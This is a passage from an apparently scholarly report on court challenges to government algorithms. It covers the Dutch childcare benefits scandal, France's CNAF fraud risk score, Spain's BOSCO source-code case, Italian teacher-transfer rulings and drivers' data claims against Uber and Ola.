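On 23 October 2019 the court gave two rulings that required the tax authority to apply the principle of proportionality both when it determines entitlement and when it reclaims money. The judges reinterpreted the relevant provisions, which Parliament had not changed. They explained that the large number of similar cases and publications by the National Ombudsman and the government's scientific council had made the financial damage increasingly clear. They also allowed parents who had lost under the old rule to ask for a new decision.

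Parliament's inquiry, published in December 2020, nevertheless blamed the courts alongside the legislature and the tax authority. It accused the administrative judges of neglecting their duty to protect individuals and of helping for years to maintain a harsh practice the law did not require. Van Ettekoven (2021), the president of the judicial division, responded in a law journal that it was decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the highest administrative court on the law. By November 2021 the division had accepted the criticism. It concluded in its review that it could and should have changed course earlier, and that it had become caught in a legal trap of its own making.

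The review recommends that judges question the government's information more critically and investigate the facts themselves when the parties are unequal. It also proposes appointing colleagues to argue against the expected outcome in pivotal cases. Since July 2021, the court has been able to invite outsiders to explain the practical effects of a ruling. With these reforms, judges would notice a harsh rule sooner, but they would discover a selection model only if they asked how the parent had been chosen and received a true answer.

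The district courts also reviewed their own role. Most of their judges remembered the cases from 2010 to 2013 as fairly clear, because parents had often failed several requirements at once. According to Advocatie, the judiciary later studied how family judges had dealt with affected parents, and its researchers analysed rulings on 397 children in a study of debts and removals from the home.

### A strict rule or a hidden model?

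Judges may have failed these parents because they deferred to a harsh statute, or because they did not know that an algorithm helped choose whom to check. The worked example helps separate these explanations. If the judges had known everything about the model but had kept the all-or-nothing rule, the parents would still have owed €15,937 for 2014, unless the court had annulled the order because the selection was discriminatory. Annulment could have saved a parent whom the nationality indicator had singled out, but not a Dutch neighbour who had made the same mistake. If the judges had known nothing about the model but had required proportionality, both parents would have owed €2,174.30.

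The strict rule therefore explains most of the financial harm to parents who could prove a large part of their costs. The timing supports this, since the court adopted the rule in 2011 and 2012, before the CAF team existed, and dropped it nine months before the data protection authority published its findings on the model. To explain why the change came so late, the review lists the court's interpretation of the law, the pressure for consistency, the settlements and poor information about debt collection, but not the risk model.

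The hidden selection explains which families had to prove their costs. A proportionate rule would have reduced what families owed for each mistake, but it would not have made the checks fairer. It would also have done little for parents without any proof of payment, since the court still considers full repayment proportionate for them. It is harder to say how much of the total harm fell on people because of their nationality. The parliamentary inquiry does not settle this, because risk profiles were outside its remit.

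The court deferred largely to the tax authority's interpretation, so "deference to a harsh statute" is also a slightly generous description. Parliament did want strictness. The Council of State's advisory division had warned that a mass scheme of this kind needed a hardship clause, but the government ignored the advice and the lower house voted down amendments to add one. The court concluded from this that it had no room for leniency. But the statute contained no rule on partial proof, and the Rotterdam judges decided that this left room for leniency. Most legal scholars who have since commented consider the court's old reading wrong, although a minority defend it and no criticism appeared in the journals before October 2019.

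### Who exposed it

The people who uncovered the scandal used the courts alongside other channels. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for parents in the CAF 11 case, litigated and approached journalists, the ombudsman, the data protection authority, professors, politicians and sources inside the tax authority, according to Raad voor Rechtsbijstand's *Update Subsidieregeling pakket rechtsbijstand herstelregelingen Kinderopvangtoeslag*. In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered a spreadsheet in which the tax authority recorded parents' second nationalities. The tax news site Nextens reports that a nursery in Almere raised the alarm after half its parents lost their benefit, almost all of them of foreign descent. Both businesses had many clients in the same position, so they could see a pattern that a judge with a single file could not.

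The ombudsman reported on the 232 families in August 2017, and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw investigated the use of nationality. The data protection authority received its first tip in April 2017. It took more than three years to establish the facts by visiting the department's offices, demanding documents, questioning staff and inspecting the computer systems. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

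### Redress

The government announced the first compensation for the CAF 11 parents in November 2019 and later extended it to others. In December 2020 it promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. About 69,000 parents had applied by the time registration closed at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the State had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Assessing losses above the standard sum has taken much longer, and in 2025 officials were planning for this work to continue beyond 2026.

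District courts in Rotterdam and Overijssel ruled that the State had acted unlawfully in several old benefit decisions because it could not show that it had taken sufficient account of proportionality. According to an answer to questions in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the government accepted the Rotterdam judgment and, with it, liability for every decision for which it had already granted compensation. It did not fully accept the Overijssel judgment. When the government proposed to extend the compensation scheme to further groups, the advisory division of the Raad van State acknowledged the generous intention but warned of growing imbalances between claimants and questioned whether the State could carry out the plan without further delay.

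## France: the challenge to the family benefits risk score

Opponents of France's family benefits risk score have given the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, the code of the current version, its weights and an internal study of the people it singles out. The Dutch claimants defeated SyRI, a similar system, without seeing its model, and the judges in the childcare cases never examined the model that helped select parents.

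They expected a public hearing in spring 2026. Searches up to early December 2026 found no judgment or preliminary reference to the Court of Justice, though either may exist. So the dispute is mainly evidence of what an operator discloses and changes while a case is pending, without any known court order.

### How the score works

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) is France's national family benefits fund. Its local offices, called CAFs, pay out benefits that include housing aid, a minimum income benefit and a top-up for low-paid workers. These benefits reach 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children, according to an English version of the court application published by Amnesty International (2024). La Quadrature du Net (2026), the digital rights association leading the case, reports that an algorithm processes these people's data every month and produces more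 than 13 million scores, roughly one per household.

The score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a recipient has been overpaid. This covers more than fraud, since people can also be overpaid because they reported a pay rise two months late or misread a form.

The program calculates the score with a logistic regression. Each relevant fact about a household has a coefficient, and the program adds up the coefficients and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. In an older version, the coefficients ranged from -0.81 to +0.89, according to Couturier, a member of the French parliament, in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*. Anyone who has the coefficients and a household's data can work out the score by hand, which is not true of deep learning.

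CNAF replaced the model in January 2026. The new version covers the previous two years and calculates two scores, one for the months in which a national system pre-filled the recipient's income and one for the months in which it did not. A final program combines them. The claimants' brief of 30 January 2026, La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, lists the variables that raise the score and their odds ratios. An odds ratio is how much a characteristic multiplies the odds of an overpayment, so a ratio above 1 raises the score and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

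| Characteristic of the household | Odds ratio, months without pre-filled income | Odds ratio, months with pre-filled income |
|---|---:|---:|
| In-work benefit averaging over €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| All benefits together averaging over €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| All benefits together averaging €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| A child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Two or more changes in minimum income entitlement within 24 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
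| A partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In an invented example, a household's other characteristics give it a 10 per cent probability of an overpayment, or odds of 1 to 9. One partner has a low-paid job and the other has no job. The household receives €700 a month in benefits, including €300 of in-work benefit. In months without pre-filled income, its odds are multiplied by 2.7 × 1.5 × 1.3, or about 5.3, and its score is 0.37. A household that starts from the same 10 per cent but earns twice the minimum wage and has none of these characteristics scores 0.05.

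CNAF sends its inspectors what it calls datamining lists, which contain the files with the highest scores. The files are in order of score, but the inspectors do not see the scores. Staff check almost all files in the top 1 per cent and check files further down much less often, according to minutes of the fund's AI ethics committee quoted by the claimants. In 2021 the lists led to 254,158 checks, covering about 1.9 per cent of the 13.66 million households that received benefits.

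Checks can also start in other ways, including several thousand a year that follow police requests, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). The group challenged the underlying data-sharing rules in a separate case in November 2026. CNAF (2026) reported 29.2 million checks of all kinds in 2025 and €508.8 million of detected fraud, up from €449.2 million in 2024. These totals do not show how much of the fraud inspectors would have missed without the score.

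### A case against an unpublished decision

Fifteen organisations filed case 498440 on 15 October 2024. They include La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France, the social workers' association ANAS, a lawyers' union and groups that represent unemployed people, migrants and disabled people. ANAS's *15 organisations de la société civile attaquent l'algorithme de notation* (2024) called the case the first against a targeting algorithm run by a body with a public-service mission. That can only be true of France, since the SyRI case was four years older.

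The claimants needed a decision to challenge, but CNAF had never published its decision to score recipients. They inferred from various documents and communications that one existed, and asked CNAF's director to repeal it. The director did not reply, and French law treats such silence as a refusal, in this case dated 16 September 2024. In the application that ANAS has published, the claimants ask the court to annul that refusal and order CNAF to repeal the scoring decision. In the terms used earlier, this is a claim for correction. The claimants do not seek an explanation of anyone's score, and none of them is an individual recipient.

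Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026, among them the trade union confederation CGT, AlgorithmWatch and European Digital Rights. La Quadrature du Net describes them as new plaintiffs, but the brief lists them as interveners, who support a claim others have brought. In October 2025, the Défenseur des droits, the French rights ombudsman, had sent the court an opinion, which La Quadrature du Net says confirmed the discrimination.

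### Does the score decide anything?

CNAF's arguments are available mainly as quoted and summarised in the claimants' brief, so this account of them relies on the fund's opponents.

The parties disagree first about GDPR Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions. CNAF argues that calculating a score is not a decision. It says that the first decision is to open a check, and that this does not meet the conditions of Article 22 either. It also argues that the score does not significantly affect anyone and that only an administrative act can be a decision.

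The claimants reply that "decision" has its own meaning in EU law, which does not depend on how French administrative law classifies an act. They rely on a Court of Justice ruling about credit scores, which a later section covers. In their view, the score largely determines who faces a check, even if an inspector formally opens it. They also argue that if the score had no significant effect on who gets checked, CNAF could not claim that it needs to process so many people's data to produce it.

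A score could be very useful for allocating inspectors' time even if the resulting check were a minor event for the household, so the claimants still have to show that being checked affects people in a way similar to a legal decision. The Hague judges found that SyRI's risk reports had such an effect, but a French court does not have to follow their ruling.

On human involvement, the claimants' best evidence is that nearly all households with risk scores in the top 1 per cent are checked. An inspector seems to add little to the ranking for those households. Other factors must play a larger part for a household at, say, the third percentile from the top, so it is harder to call that outcome automated.

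CNAF's own advisers warned of a "real risk" that a court would reclassify the process as an automated decision if it considered the score decisive, even with a person involved. The warning appears in minutes of a meeting on 4 November 2025, published by CNAF (2025). The minutes also note that the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to abandon such targeting models, and that CNAF would find it difficult to avoid a debate about random checks. The warning is not quite an admission by CNAF, because some of the claimants sit on the ethics committee and it may have come from them.

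### Proportionality

The claimants argue that the processing is disproportionate because the algorithm performs poorly compared with the fund's other ways of choosing files to check. They base this claim on CNAF's own statistics, and CNAF disputes it. They add that a controller has to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR, so CNAF must prove that the algorithm works.

CNAF is in a stronger position than the Dutch government was with SyRI, since its lists lead to a quarter of a million checks a year. But that number doesn't show whether the checks were worthwhile. It would be useful to compare the overpayments found through the score with those found in a random sample of the same size, and to consider whether the difference justifies profiling about half the population.

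### Discrimination in the results

The claim of indirect discrimination rests largely on a document that CNAF's statistics department wrote in October 2025. It covers every recipient in 2024 and compares the households with the highest 5 per cent of scores with recipients as a whole. According to the claimants, the top group contained disproportionate numbers of:

- single parents, and in particular single mothers
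- households with children, including recipients of an allowance for disabled children
- households with an unemployed adult or an income below the minimum wage
- recipients of more than three benefits, or of more than €600 a month
- couples with one or two foreign partners, and households with a member from outside the EU

The claimants' list of the variables that raise the score includes neither sex nor nationality. An outsider who read only the code might therefore have missed these patterns, which appear when someone runs the model on real households and tallies the results. One link to single mothers is visible in the variables, though. In months without pre-filled income, a household that could be entitled to child support has an odds ratio of 1.9, whether or not it declared any. Only households to which child support cannot apply get a neutral 1.0.

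CNAF responded that its own study was not reliable or significant. The claimants answered that the study covers the whole population, so sampling cannot have distorted it, and that the 1.9 per cent of households checked through the lists fall almost entirely within the top 5 per cent. They therefore consider it extremely unlikely that the pattern disappears among the households actually checked. Their inference is sound but unconfirmed, and CNAF could settle the matter by publishing the same comparison for those households.

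In a passage the claimants quote, the fund wrote that the targeting tends "by construction" to concern low-income households more than better-off ones, but to concern households with no income less. It also defended this pattern, arguing that random selection, or selection by the amount of benefit, would put pressure on different groups. The claimants argue that this construction is what makes the system discriminatory.

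Benefits that depend on a fluctuating income need constant recalculation, so they probably produce more overpayments, and any accurate model would direct more inspections to the people who receive them. CNAF's opponents deal with this point too quickly. Overrepresentation by itself does not prove unlawful discrimination, because an operator can justify it. The claimants, supported by the Défenseur des droits, say that no legitimate aim justifies it here. The answer probably depends on the evidence of how much more effective the score is than a fairer method. It may also differ between groups, because CNAF can explain more easily why it checks people with irregular earnings than why it checks more foreigners.

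### Discrimination in the variables

The claimants also allege direct discrimination, which is harder for an operator to justify. A French law of 27 May 2008 prohibits treating people less favourably on listed grounds, and the claimants invoke two of them, family situation and economic vulnerability. They argue that if receiving the minimum income benefit raises a person's score, the model counts economic vulnerability against them.

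CNAF replied that it cannot do without these data because it needs them to calculate benefits and take account of the household. The claimants accept that it needs them for that purpose. They argue that the harm comes from using the same information, such as how many children a person has, to move that person up a list of people to investigate.

That distinction is convincing, and it applies beyond this case, because agencies often collect data for one purpose and then find them useful for another. Some of the claims are weaker. In their December 2025 reply, also published by ANAS, the claimants argue that targeting single-parent families is direct discrimination on grounds of sex. But men head some of these families, so a court would more naturally treat this as indirect discrimination.

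### How the code and the study came out

CNAF made its first disclosures before the lawsuit. La Quadrature du Net asked for the source code under the access law described earlier, and the Cada, the commission that handles such disputes, gave its opinion in December 2022. In March 2023 CNAF released parts of old versions. With their application, the claimants filed the variables and odds ratios of the 2010 and 2014 models and a technical manual for the 2018 model, which was then in use. CNAF refused to release the code of the model in use.

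CNAF gave the internal study to the members of the ethics committee without marking it confidential. Because some claimants were members, the study was in the court file by 10 December 2025. CNAF objected to its inclusion. The claimants answered that the study was an administrative document that anyone could request, and that some of them had already requested it.

On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the four programs that make up the new model, with the coefficients and an explanatory note. Five days later it filed a brief that, according to the claimants, still defended keeping the current code secret and did not mention the publication.

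The old code was released a year and a half before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit did not cause its release. The lawsuit did not force the release of the study either, but it turned the study into evidence that CNAF had to answer in writing. Otherwise, the study might have stayed in a committee's papers.

It is difficult to tell whether the lawsuit led CNAF to publish its current code, but the evidence suggests that it played a part. CNAF had refused to publish the code before it was sued, then published it fifteen months afterwards, shortly before the written phase closed. Its advisers had discussed the risk of litigation in November, and the SyRI judgment had shown how badly secrecy can damage a government's defence.

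CNAF (2026) explains the new model differently, as part of a strategy based on trust, with an ethics charter and a committee that includes user associations. Pre-filled incomes had also changed the data the model runs on, which was a practical reason to replace it. Public criticism began before the lawsuit. La Quadrature du Net published its analysis of the old code in November 2023, and Couturier raised it in parliament.

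Most likely, CNAF needed a new model anyway, and the lawsuit and the criticism made it much harder to keep that model secret. Nobody outside the fund can separate the two influences. The right of access had existed throughout, but it had not been enough to obtain the code of a model in use.

Voluntary disclosure also let CNAF choose what to release. It published the model it was about to defend in public, but not the 2018 model, which was in use when the director refused to repeal the scoring. La Quadrature du Net requested the 2018 version on 28 January 2026 and had received no reply when the claimants filed their brief two days later. The claimants therefore knew the weights of the new model and of two obsolete ones, but not of the model they had sued over. A judge could have ordered CNAF to disclose that specific version.

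### When the model changes during the case

The replacement creates a legal difficulty if the judges examine only one model, because the 2018 model no longer runs and the 2025 model did not exist when the claimants sued.

To deal with this, the claimants ask the court, if their other arguments fail, to end the scoring decision with effect from 1 January 2026. They rely on a 2021 case brought by the lawyers' association ELENA France, in which the Conseil d'État set out what happens when circumstances change after a public body adopts a general rule. The judge first considers whether to annul the rule. If the judge does not annul it and it is still in effect, the claimant can ask for its repeal on the ground that it has since become unlawful. The judge then applies the law and the facts as they stand on the day of judgment, and may postpone the repeal to a later date. The claimants say the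 internal study found the same groups overrepresented under both models.

They may not need the fallback. In a 2019 case brought by an association of "accidental Americans" (people with US nationality through birth alone), the Conseil d'État held that a judge reviewing a refusal to repeal a general rule must assess that rule as of the day of the judgment. This brings the new model directly into the case. It also helps the operator, because the judge cannot annul the refusal if a change of circumstances has cured the illegality. CNAF could in principle have won after using an unlawful model for seven years, by replacing it with a lawful one before the judgment.

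The claimants challenged the decision to process data in order to give every recipient a risk score and direct checks accordingly, without naming the 2018 model. That description fits both the 2018 and 2025 models, which gives the claimants some protection against the case ending because the model changed. CNAF could still argue that the 2025 model rests on a new decision, which would need a new challenge. But if changing the coefficients were enough to end a case, an operator could escape review by updating its software before the court ruled.

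Even after a complete victory, repeal would take effect only for the future, so it would not cancel past checks or compensate anyone who went through one. People who wanted compensation would have to bring their own claims, and for checks before 2026 they would need to know how the 2018 model scored them.

The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice. Bastien Le Querrec, a legal officer at La Quadrature du Net, says this would produce a decision for the whole of Europe. The Court of Justice took a little over two years to decide the credit-score case the claimants rely on. CNAF used its 2018 model for roughly seven years, so its new model might still be in use after a reference of that length, though nothing would prevent CNAF from changing the coefficients while the case was pending.

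## Spain and Italy: source code released by court order

CNAF published its current code during a lawsuit, without any known order from a judge. In Italy and Spain, courts did order ministries to hand over source code, the instructions programmers write for a computer. The Italian education ministry complied, and engineers analysed its program. The Spanish government had not complied by the end of 2025, more than three months after it lost in the Supreme Court.

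### How BOSCO decides who gets the discount

Spain's *bono social* takes 35 per cent off the energy part of a vulnerable household's electricity bill, or 50 per cent if it is severely vulnerable, according to the Supreme Court's judgment in the case (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). A household can qualify if its income is below a limit, which depends on its size and rises for circumstances such as disability or single parenthood. Some groups qualify whatever their income, including large families and pensioners on the minimum retirement or incapacity pension.

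People apply to their electricity supplier, which enters their details in BOSCO, a program on a ministry's website. BOSCO checks official records and displays one of three answers: the applicant meets the requirements, does not meet them, or could not be checked. The supplier must follow the answer. BOSCO gives no reasons when it finds that someone does not meet the requirements. This keeps sensitive facts, such as a history of gender violence, from the electricity company, but applicants have no other way to learn why they were refused. In November 2024 the Spanish data protection authority classified BOSCO's answers as solely automated decisions under GDPR Article 22.

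BOSCO translates the conditions in a 2017 decree into code and, unlike the French score, makes no estimates. Every application therefore has a legally correct answer, though the program may not give it.

Civio, a foundation that monitors Spanish public institutions, built a web tool that told people whether they were entitled to the discount. Some users reported that they had been refused the discount even though the tool had found them eligible. Civio later told the courts that BOSCO wrongly turned down widows and asked large families for consent that the rules did not require.

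It is unclear how many people these errors affected. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* reports that half a million people who might be eligible for the discount were refused it. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving it. But Civio blames the complicated application process and the lack of information about refusals as well as the software, so neither figure measures BOSCO's mistakes.

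### The request and two defeats

In September 2018 Civio used Spain's transparency law to request the program's technical specification, test results and source code, and any other document showing how it worked. The law lets anyone make such a request without giving a reason. The ministry did not reply, which counted as a refusal, and Civio complained to the transparency council, the body that reviews refusals.

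In February 2019 the council gave the ministry ten working days to hand over everything except the code. It rejected the ministry's claims about national and public security because the ministry had merely asserted them. But it refused access to the code because it accepted that the code was the state's intellectual property.

The ministry then supplied a functional analysis that describes what BOSCO does and test cases that list typical applicants and how the program should respond to each. Civio has published both documents, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

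A judge used this partial disclosure against Civio when dismissing its claim in December 2021. In the judge's view, the two documents already showed how the program worked and that it worked correctly, so the alleged errors were unfounded. The judge also reasoned that a public authority, not a program, made the decision, and that anyone who disagreed could challenge it.

The security objection rested on reports by the official whose department ran BOSCO and by the national cryptology centre. They warned that attackers could study the code for "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws the developers don't know about and so haven't fixed. Attackers might then reach records of disability or gender violence, or the tax and social security databases connected to the program. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) notes that the official report also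 listed cryptocurrency mining among the dangers. The national court, the Audiencia Nacional, accepted the objection in April 2024, dismissed the appeal and ordered Civio to pay costs.

### The Supreme Court's reply on intellectual property

On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned both judgments and ordered the state to give Civio the code. By then the transparency council had changed its position on access to algorithms and no longer defended its 2019 decision.

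Civio had argued that BOSCO's code worked like a regulation, because it determined who received the discount, and that Spanish law gives no copyright in regulations. The court rejected this argument, holding that BOSCO is an ordinary computer program and that copyright protects its code. However, the transparency law requires intellectual property to be weighed against the public interest in access, and the court gave the state's interest little weight. Copyright exists to let authors recover their investment and earn a reward, but the state had written BOSCO for a public task, as legislation required, and was not competing with anyone.

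This argument is convincing for software that a ministry writes itself, but weaker for software it buys from a company, which may sell the same product to other customers and lose money if a competitor sees the code. The credit-score cases also involve private companies' trade secrets.

The court added that the state could reduce the remaining risk by attaching conditions to access, such as forbidding Civio to distribute the code or use it for other purposes, or requiring confidentiality. It suggested these conditions in its reasoning but did not include them in the order.

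### The reply on security

The Supreme Court could not reopen the lower courts' factual finding that disclosure would make vulnerabilities more serious. It could only decide whether this risk justified secrecy, and it found that the lower courts had never weighed the risk against the benefits of access. The cryptology centre had written that revealing source code aggravates the vulnerabilities of *any* program. The court reasoned that if this were enough to justify secrecy, no public body would ever have to disclose code, and the legislature had not created such an absolute exception.

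The court also noted that BOSCO's code contains no applicants' personal data. It considered the risks poorly specified and confined to a narrow task, which the state had called merely auxiliary. It added that openness can improve security, because officials take more care with code that others will read, and outside readers find flaws that the developers missed. Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, which also handled sensitive information.

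The court's two replies partly conflict. Outside readers can find flaws only if they can see the code, but the confidentiality conditions suggested to protect copyright would limit access to Civio and perhaps a few experts. The state would then face most of the risk of a leak without much of the benefit of public scrutiny.

Civio's fallback request offered a better answer to the security objection. At the hearing, Civio asked for at least the part of the code that produces the decision, so that it could compare the conditions there with those in the legislation. An attacker learns little from an income limit that the official gazette has already published. The code that handles logins and database connections is much more useful for an attack, and Civio did not need it to check the rules. The state replied that its objections applied to the whole program and that Civio had not identified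 which parts were safe, though Civio could hardly have done so without seeing them. Because the court granted access to all the code, it did not have to rule on the fallback. Releasing only the decision code might be a sensible compromise in a case where the security risk is better documented.

The court also held that the two documents were not enough, because a functional explanation does not let anyone check exactly whether the program's instructions match the legal requirements. The lack of reasons for refusals strengthened Civio's case, since it makes errors harder to detect, and an automated program repeats each error for everyone in the same position.

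Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) reads the judgment as requiring transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights. That is fair, but the court held only that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, and it relied on BOSCO's role in granting a social benefit to people in need. A ministry that explained each refusal properly, or used the program for something less important, could still argue that a description of the program is enough.

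### What the Spanish government handed over

The order contains no deadline and no penalty for delay. Under Spanish procedure, a party that wins against a public body can generally ask a court to enforce the judgment after two months, so it is again up to the winner to obtain compliance. Civio wrote in its management report for 2025 that it still did not have the code at the end of the year.

It is not clear whether the government has since handed over the code. The case files Civio has put online include the judgment and the two documents from 2019, but not the code. That proves little, because Civio might have had to promise to keep the code confidential.

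The documented result is a right to disclosure, which Civio obtained after seven years, and two documents it received near the beginning. The judgment does not correct any refusal. A widow whom BOSCO wrongly turned down in 2018 would have to pursue her own complaint, though she could use any error Civio found in the code as evidence.

The precedent may matter more than the code. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, reports that Civio is preparing new requests that cite the judgment, including requests about algorithms in the social security and public employment services. If other authorities accept the ruling, the next requester will not have to wait seven years. But authorities can still try to argue that their systems differ from BOSCO. The Supreme Court also let the state introduce new grounds for secrecy during the litigation, which makes it harder for requesters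 to know at the outset which arguments they will have to answer.

### Italy: the program that moved teachers

In 2016 the Italian education ministry used a program to assign teachers, many of them hired under a major school reform the year before, to posts across the country. Teachers listed the places they wanted, and the program was supposed to assign posts based on these preferences, the teachers' rankings and the vacancies. Some teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces even though posts they had asked for were free.

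The teachers' union Gilda asked for the algorithm behind the transfers between provinces, and the ministry refused in September 2016. The union challenged the refusal before TAR Lazio, the regional administrative court in Rome, which ordered access in March 2017. The ministry had offered a description of the algorithm in ordinary Italian, but the court held, as the Spanish Supreme Court would eight years later, that a description gives people less information than the code. It treated the program as an administrative act in digital form, subject to the ordinary rules on access to documents. It also held that copyright did not prevent access, because copyright protects the author against commercial exploitation and the union only wanted to read the program.

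The ministry handed over the source code, and four engineers from two universities in Rome examined it for the union and its lawyer. According to Molise Tabloid, a regional news site, they found the code confused, incomplete and redundant. The program used two programming languages, one of them very old, and handled its input data wrongly.

Gaps and badly handled inputs are the more serious of these criticisms, because they could explain why the program ignored preferences. Old or repetitive code can still assign every teacher correctly, so its style is poor evidence that anyone was sent to the wrong school. The experts were working for one side, but their report shows that disclosure can help a claimant who has people able to read the code. The union had suspected an error, and now it could say where in the program to look for it.

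### The Council of State's three principles

Teachers also challenged the assignments themselves. In April 2019 Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, ruled for a group of them in *Sentenza n. 2270*. It accepted that public bodies may use algorithms, and saw advantages in speed and consistency. But it reasoned that an algorithm that assigns posts is an administrative rule in mathematical form, so citizens and judges must be able to understand it. The court held that the inability to understand how the program had distributed the posts was enough on its own to invalidate the procedure. The system's opacity counted against the state, as it did in the SyRI case.

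In May 2019 the Lazio court in Rome took a stricter view, holding that an algorithm cannot replace human reasoning in an administrative procedure. It argued that without reasons, neither the person concerned nor a judge can follow how the authority reached its decision, which undermines the constitutional right to a defence. La Nuova Procedura Civile (2019), a legal journal, noted that this partly contradicted the Council of State's judgment from the month before.

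The Council of State settled the matter on 13 December 2019 in three judgments, numbers 8472 to 8474, which Azzena (2021) groups with the April ruling as the source of a legal framework for administrative algorithms. The dispute in Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 8472/2019* (2019) concerned secondary school teachers who said an unknown and malfunctioning algorithm had transferred them without regard to their preferences. The court again allowed algorithms in principle, but ruled against the ministry and set three conditions, which it drew largely from the GDPR:

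- **The algorithm must be knowable.** People must be able to find out that an automated process exists and understand how it works, including who designed it, which data it uses and what priorities it applies. A company that supplies software for the exercise of public power has to accept this and cannot rely on confidentiality.
- **It must not decide alone.** Someone in the process must be able to check the result and either confirm or reject it.
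- **It must not discriminate.** The authority must use suitable methods and accurate data, and correct factors that produce discriminatory effects.

BOSCO would have trouble meeting the second condition, since the supplier has to pass on whatever answer appears on the screen. The Spanish judges ordered disclosure but did not object to the automation. The Italian court's first condition requires more than disclosing code. Under the April judgment, the authority must also provide an explanation that translates the technical rule back into the legal rule. A teacher who receives thousands of lines in an obsolete programming language still lacks that explanation. *Considerazioni sul procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico* likewise concludes that access to source code alone does not satisfy the transparency principle.

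### What source code can show

A short eligibility test shows why Civio wanted the code as well as the description. Suppose that an invented law grants a discount to households with an annual income of up to €12,000, plus €3,000 for each member after the first. Households in which someone receives a minimum retirement, incapacity or widow's pension qualify whatever their income. A programmer writes:

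```
limit = 12000 + 3000 * (members - 1)

if minimum_pension and pension_type in ["retirement", "incapacity"]:
    result = "eligible"
elif income <= limit:
    result = "eligible"
else:
    result = "not eligible"
```

A widow on the minimum pension lives with her son, and their combined income is €19,000 a year. The law entitles them to the discount. But the program's list omits widow's pensions, so it applies the income test and rejects them because they are over the €15,000 limit. Anyone who compares the law with the list in the third line can see the mistake.

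The mistake is much harder to see without reading the code. A widow who lives alone on €9,000 passes the income test and receives the discount, so the program seems to treat widows correctly. A functional description might truthfully state that the program "checks for qualifying minimum pensions" without revealing the error. The official test cases could also miss it, because a programmer who forgot widows when writing the code may well have forgotten them in the tests too.

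But a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether the program's input data is accurate, how many widows applied, or whether the ministry disclosed the same version that it runs. If the population register still lists a daughter who moved out, for example, the program will calculate the wrong limit even though its formula is correct. The reviewer can check the version by giving the disclosed program and the running one the same applications and comparing the answers. Checking the data and counting the applicants require records of real decisions, like those behind CNAF's internal study.

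### When the behaviour is not in the code

Source code reveals much less about a model trained on past cases. Suppose a city uses a program to choose which benefit claims to inspect. The code multiplies each fact about a claimant by a weight, adds up the results and selects everyone who scores above 0.6. The weights are in a separate file, which a training program produced from earlier inspections.

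The city trains the model twice, first on old inspection files and then on data from households inspected at random. Most of the fraud recorded in the old files is in the northern district because inspectors mostly went there.

| | Trained on old inspections | Trained on random inspections |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weight for having moved recently | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight for living in the northern district | 0.5 | 0.1 |
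| Score of a northern resident who moved recently | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Result | Inspected | Not inspected |

The source code is identical in both cases. A claimant who obtained only the code would learn that the program adds up weighted facts, but not that one version treats the northern district as suspicious. The claimant would need the weights to see that, and the training data to understand why. A person can read two weights, or the few dozen in a model like CNAF's. In a large neural network, millions of weights or more act together and hardly any of them means anything by itself, so a reviewer has to run the model on many cases and compare the results.

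This limits how far the BOSCO judgment can apply. The Tribunal Supremo reasoned that the grounds for an automated decision lie in the parameters that shape the source code, and that access to the code lets people compare those parameters with the legislation. That reasoning fits a program that translates a decree into code. But no legislator decided that living in the north should count for 0.5 in the city's model, so there is no legal text to check that weight against. A claimant could still use the judgment's broader principle, that citizens must receive the information they need to understand an automated process, to ask for the weights and test results as well as the code.

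The training data would be harder to obtain. The Spanish court could quickly dismiss the data protection objection because BOSCO's code contains no personal data. Old inspection files consist almost entirely of personal data, so an authority would have a much stronger reason to refuse to release them, and a judge might have to settle for anonymised statistics or a closed inspection.

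## Uber and Ola: drivers seek explanations in Amsterdam

A group of drivers for Uber and Ola, two companies whose apps connect passengers with private-hire cars, asked for the data the companies held on them and an explanation of the automated decisions about their work. This was narrower than the request of the Spanish and Italian claimants, who wanted to read whole programs. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of the drivers' requests. Six months later Uber still had not told two of the drivers why its software had flagged them for fraud, and it owed them €584,000 in periodic penalty payments.

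### Why the drivers sued in Amsterdam

James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who won a case against Uber in the UK Supreme Court in February 2021, led the litigation for a group of British drivers and one driver from Portugal, according to UK Human Rights Blog (2021). Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023) describes three cases: four drivers challenged the deactivation of their Uber accounts, six asked Uber for their data, and three asked Ola for theirs. Worker Info Exchange, a data rights organisation that Farrar directs, brought the cases in support of members of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU).

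Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam and Ola also had a Dutch company, so the drivers could sue both in the Netherlands. The GDPR covers data processing by a company established in the EU, wherever the people concerned live. British drivers could therefore still use EU law against Uber after that law stopped applying in the United Kingdom at the end of 2020.

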